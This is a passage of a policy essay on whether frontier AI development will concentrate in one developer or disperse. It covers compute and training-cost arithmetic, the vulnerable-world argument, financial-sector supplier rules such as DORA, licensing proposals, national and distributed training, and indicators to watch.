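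Doubling both labour and computing power doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. A developer could download an open-weight model that was as good a researcher as Anthropic's and still fall behind because it lacked the chips to test the model's ideas.

Another explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments running since 2024, notes that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast that year. The change came with reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. If both changes had the same cause, METR measured a rival's method spreading to a second company, which is closer to dispersal than to a runaway lead. This explanation fits the finding in Epoch AI's *Have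 AI capabilities accelerated?* that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others. It also fits the drop in METR's estimate to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. But METR saw evidence that outsiders haven't, so its explanation could still be right.

### Ideas spread more easily than chips

Anthropic's own figures provide the strongest argument that a lead won't last. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in models' abilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

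That is a surprisingly small amount of computing. If an H100 chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, about 40% of its maximum, then

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

A developer could do this in three months with about 32,000 chips, less than 0.2% of those sold worldwide by the end of 2025. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, this would cost about $210 million, which many large companies and most rich governments could afford.

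But besides the final training run, a newcomer would have to pay for the experiments that lead to a good method, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Copied methods may also be worth less to a small developer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which the mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ calculations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A university would train at about the smaller scale and Moonshot at about the larger, so Moonshot would gain far more from copying the design.

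Money reinforces the advantage in chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a cycle in which revenue pays for computing power, which produces better models and more revenue. By Todd's count, the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd also says that fierce competition from open models pushes prices down, which somewhat weakens the cycle.

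Methods have been spreading within months, while chips stay with whoever could pay for them. If that continues, several well-funded developers should stay near the front, and everyone else will use their models. One company is more likely to take a large lead if developers stop releasing their best models and, at the same time, chips for experiments become so scarce that rivals can't test what they learn. Chips would become that scarce if two companies end up using most of the world's computing power, as one projection has it.

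### Fewer hands or more

Some researchers think a small number of AI developers would be an advantage. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the general argument by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's example is an imaginary world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from materials found at home. That world would need some way to stop nearly everyone from trying, because a tiny fraction of people could destroy it.

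The arithmetic behind this is hard to escape. If each of *n* actors has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five actors each have a 1% chance of using a dangerous ability, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. With a thousand actors, each a hundred times less likely to use it, the chance is still nearly 10%. Adding backups makes a system safer because only one has to work, but spreading a dangerous ability raises the risk because a single holder can cause harm by using it.

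*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes policies based on this argument. To prevent proliferation, it recommends treating advanced AI chips somewhat like the material for nuclear weapons. Governments would track the chips, developers would guard the weights of powerful models against theft, and safeguards would stop users from getting help with weapons. It also recommends building chip factories outside Taiwan, so it favours concentrating dangerous models but dispersing the factories they depend on.

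Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting powerful models would create the fragility it is meant to prevent. If only a few companies may hold such models, everyone builds on those few, and a single flaw or theft affects everyone. They also doubt that restriction would last, because the knowledge needed to build these models is already widespread. They would put defences where attacks land. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, but the recipient's email filter can check the sender and the link. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Bommasani, they accept that AI's abilities will keep growing quickly but still call societal resilience the most neglected defence.

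This reply is strong for fraud, where a society can absorb thousands of successful attacks and improve its filters. It would be much weaker for engineered viruses if AI made them easy to produce. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that making and releasing a virus takes materials and laboratory work, which governments can control without controlling AI models. That answer holds only while the laboratory work stays difficult.

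Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to improve defenders' odds rather than change the number of actors. *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposes "defensive acceleration", or speeding up technologies that favour defenders, such as secure software, cleaner indoor air and early detection of disease. If defence became easy enough, spreading AI widely would be safe. However, nobody can ensure that the defences arrive before the attacks.

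Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) describes a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, as a fallback if weaker measures seem insufficient. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week. Any one body could therefore stop the chips, which makes each a single point of failure for everyone who needs AI to keep running. If each body had an independent 0.1% chance of missing its signature in a given week, the chips would stop by accident in about 14% of years. Requiring only two signatures would cut that to about 1 year in 6,400, but then no single body could stop the chips when it saw a danger.

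The two camps disagree about whether defenders can contain an attack before the damage becomes irreversible, once a dangerous ability is cheap. Nobody has established the answer, and it probably differs by field. In software, defenders can repair a flaw within days and restore a damaged system from backups. The $1,000 attacks on Firefox were alarming, but they worked only until users installed the next update. People can't be protected from a new disease that quickly, because vaccines take months to make and distribute.

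They also disagree about how much time restriction gives defenders. Open-weight models have trailed by about half a year on cyber tasks, so withholding a new model's weights gives defenders only months. Tracking chips may give them less time than its supporters hoped. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that proposed agreements assume dangerous models need clusters of chips large enough to monitor. The 32,000 chips in the earlier calculation would draw about 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed by two-thirds a year, then after two years about 3,600 chips would be enough. They would draw about 5 megawatts, which many ordinary buildings with a good grid connection could supply. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models probably used more than 10²⁶ calculations, so the problem may be less urgent than it looks.

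A temporary restriction on the newest models would reduce ordinary resilience less than the argument against restrictions implies. A clinic's backup model for summarising notes has to meet a fixed standard, and models that fit on one graphics card are already a year or two behind the frontier. Withholding the weights of the most dangerous new models for a year would therefore leave the clinic's backup unchanged. A permanent ban on open weights would weaken that backup, because the clinic could never legally replace its ageing model. Small organisations' security teams would also suffer, because they need recent models.

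### What financial regulators can do

Banking has the most developed law on shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to record their technology contracts, test their systems and plan how they would leave a supplier. It also lets European authorities directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical, based on how many important firms use them and how hard they would be to replace.

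The records may be the most useful part, because an authority that combines thousands of registers can see when rival banks all rely on the same company, which no single bank can see. Shelby notes that DORA treats an AI system supporting a financial service like any other technology, so firms can't leave it out of their records or tests. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, mostly covers whether a system is safe, fair and well documented, and a model could meet all of those requirements even if a service couldn't run without it.

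The European authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025, naming 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, Oracle, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it. Banks often buy AI models through those clouds, so the list covers some models indirectly, but it covers the cloud company and not the developer that can change or withdraw the model.

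Britain regulates suppliers directly. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system. The company must then test its own resilience and report serious incidents to the Bank of England and two other regulators. The regulators published the detailed rules in November 2024, but in July 2026 Shelby still described the designation of major AI and cloud providers as something observers expected.

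Neither regime can do much to a supplier that nobody can replace. Under DORA, an overseer can inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes, but the supplier can decline if it explains why. The overseer can fine a supplier for withholding information or obstructing an inspection, by up to 1% of its average daily revenue per day for up to six months. The total is at most about 0.5% of a year's revenue, or $500 million for a company with annual revenue of $100 billion. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using the supplier. But if the banks have no substitute, that order would itself interrupt their services, which the law is meant to prevent.

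Regulators also rely on banks knowing about risks that arise further up the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a bank might not know about them. Its suppliers may keep the information confidential, the suppliers may not know either, or a risk may appear only when several companies' technology works together. A developer understands its model's weaknesses and a bank understands how it will use the model, but neither knows both. Reed and colleagues want the companies between developers and banks to have duties as well. Microsoft, one of those companies, helped fund the research.

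Financial law is also limited to the financial sector. It doesn't require a hospital to have a second model, and it can't make a foreign government restore access. But it can make banks prepare for losing access, which would have helped more in June 2026 than any power over Anthropic.

### Would licensing deepen concentration?

Developers themselves may face much stronger rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, sets out five principles for US law: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. Amodei rejects a general pause, but the plan would let the government block risky training and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Amodei doesn't call this a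 licence, but needing the government's consent to train a model is much the same as needing a licence.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his related argument in July that treating Chinese open-weight models as stolen property would deter American companies from building on them. Thinking Machines and Cursor had both built on one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) likewise suggests that the companies asking for regulation may simply want to block new competitors.

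Some people who favour regulation share the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the company that is winning the race design the rules. Karpf's objection is an argument for stricter public control, while Sacks thinks safety should be left to the developers.

Regulation's effect on concentration depends more on the details of the rules than on anyone's motives. A cost that is the same for every developer is hardest on small ones. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for future rules. At the chip price assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ calculations costs about $21 million. If compliance cost $10 million (an invented figure), it would add nearly half to the cost of that run but only 5% to the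 cost of a run of 10²⁶.

Anthropic argues for the lower threshold because the current one misses capable models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models took under 10²⁶ calculations to train") reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks relying on 10²⁶ alone left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. McCandlish also expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. This fairly answers the charge of self-interest, but it doesn't help a start-up with a $21 million model. A rule that combined the threshold with a test of what the model can do, or with the developer's total spending, would spare more newcomers. McCandlish wants regulators to consider models' abilities as well as the size of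 the training run.

Other parts of the plan would narrow the leaders' advantage. Suppose a leading developer releases a new generation every 180 days, and a 75-day wait delays the next one by the full 75 days. Its pace would fall by 29%, reducing METR's doubled speed to about 1.4 times the old speed. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the older model. Competitors below the frontier wouldn't have to wait, so they would catch up.

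Voluntary limits could have the same effect. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each developer would stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go on. If the leading American companies stopped for four months and Moonshot didn't, Moonshot could catch up. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect later training, so a company could stay within a limit based only on loss and still make its models more capable.

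Licensing would also give one government the power to stop several developers at once, even if the number of developers stayed the same. Refusing permission to train a new model would deny users an improvement but leave existing services running, whereas withdrawing models already in use, as the Commerce Department did in June, could interrupt work within hours. A law could give the licensing agency broad power over training but limit its power to withdraw models, for example by requiring notice or by letting hospitals and emergency services keep access during a dispute.

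Congress hadn't passed anything like Amodei's plan by early December. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the chances of passage to improve when Democrats take control of both houses in January, although the White House may resist.

### National models and shared training

Governments worried about depending on American or Chinese companies can train their own models. Switzerland's Apertus, which two universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, is one of the most open examples. Anyone can download its weights and inspect its training data. Other groups have tried to train models without a large data centre. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that the company Prime Intellect trained on computers in several countries, which contributors connected over the internet.

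Multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens and then by six gives the usual estimate of the calculations needed to train it, which can be compared with the legal thresholds.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Calculations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.06% |
| Apertus, larger version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6% |

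The Swiss model was thus within a factor of 16 of the limit that most 2026 Claude models stayed under. A richer country, or several countries sharing the cost, could close that gap. The resulting model still might not match Claude, because Anthropic has methods and data that the Swiss team lacked, but it could be good enough for tasks with a fixed standard.

Training over the internet has further to go, mainly because computers that train one model together have to keep exchanging updates. For a 10-billion-parameter model, at 8 bits per parameter, each exchange is 10 gigabytes and takes 80 seconds over a fast connection of one gigabit per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and an exchange follows every step, the chips sit idle 89% of the time. *DiLoCo* (Douillard and colleagues, 2023) showed on small models that computers can work separately for 500 steps between exchanges with little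 loss of quality. In the example above, that would cut idle time to under 2%.

Even if shared training works at full scale, it disperses dependence less than it seems to. INTELLECT-1's contributors used Nvidia H100s, which TSMC makes. Closing one building couldn't have stopped the training, but a halt to chip exports would delay future shared models along with everyone else's. Every copy of the finished model would also have the same flaws. Shared training mainly protects the supply of future models in case the companies that now give away their weights stop doing so.

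A national model can free a country from foreign control but create a single point of failure at home. Suppose a country's public services divide their AI use among three foreign providers with shares of 40, 30 and 30 percent, for a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 3,400. If the government orders them all to use the national model, the index rises to 10,000. The country would gain more by keeping the foreign providers for everyday work and the national model as a tested fallback. Public services would then still have a working model if a foreign government cut off the three providers or if the national model proved flawed.

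### Signs to watch

Several of these trends could reverse within a year or two, so a reader in 2028 will need newer figures. The thresholds in this table are judgements, set far enough from the 2026 figures that crossing one would be a meaningful change.

| Sign | Would favour concentration | Would favour dispersal |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag on private tests (8–10 months in 2026) | More than 18 months | Less than 6 months |
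| Pace of progress outside the leading developer | Stays the same while the leader's doubles | Rises to match within a year |
| Developers' strongest models | Stay internal for a year or more | Reach customers within a few months |
| New AI computing power used by the top two developers | More than half, several years running | Less than a third |
| Advanced chips made by companies other than TSMC (about 10%) | Still about 10% in 2030 | More than 25% |
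| Gateway records from the next big outage | Most requests fail or wait in a queue | Most move to another model within minutes |
| Frontier AI law | Equal costs for every developer, and power to withdraw models without notice | Duties that grow with a model's abilities, and protected access for essential services |
| Timed drills in hospitals, banks and emergency services | Rare, or most fallbacks fail | Routine, with most work continuing on an independent substitute |
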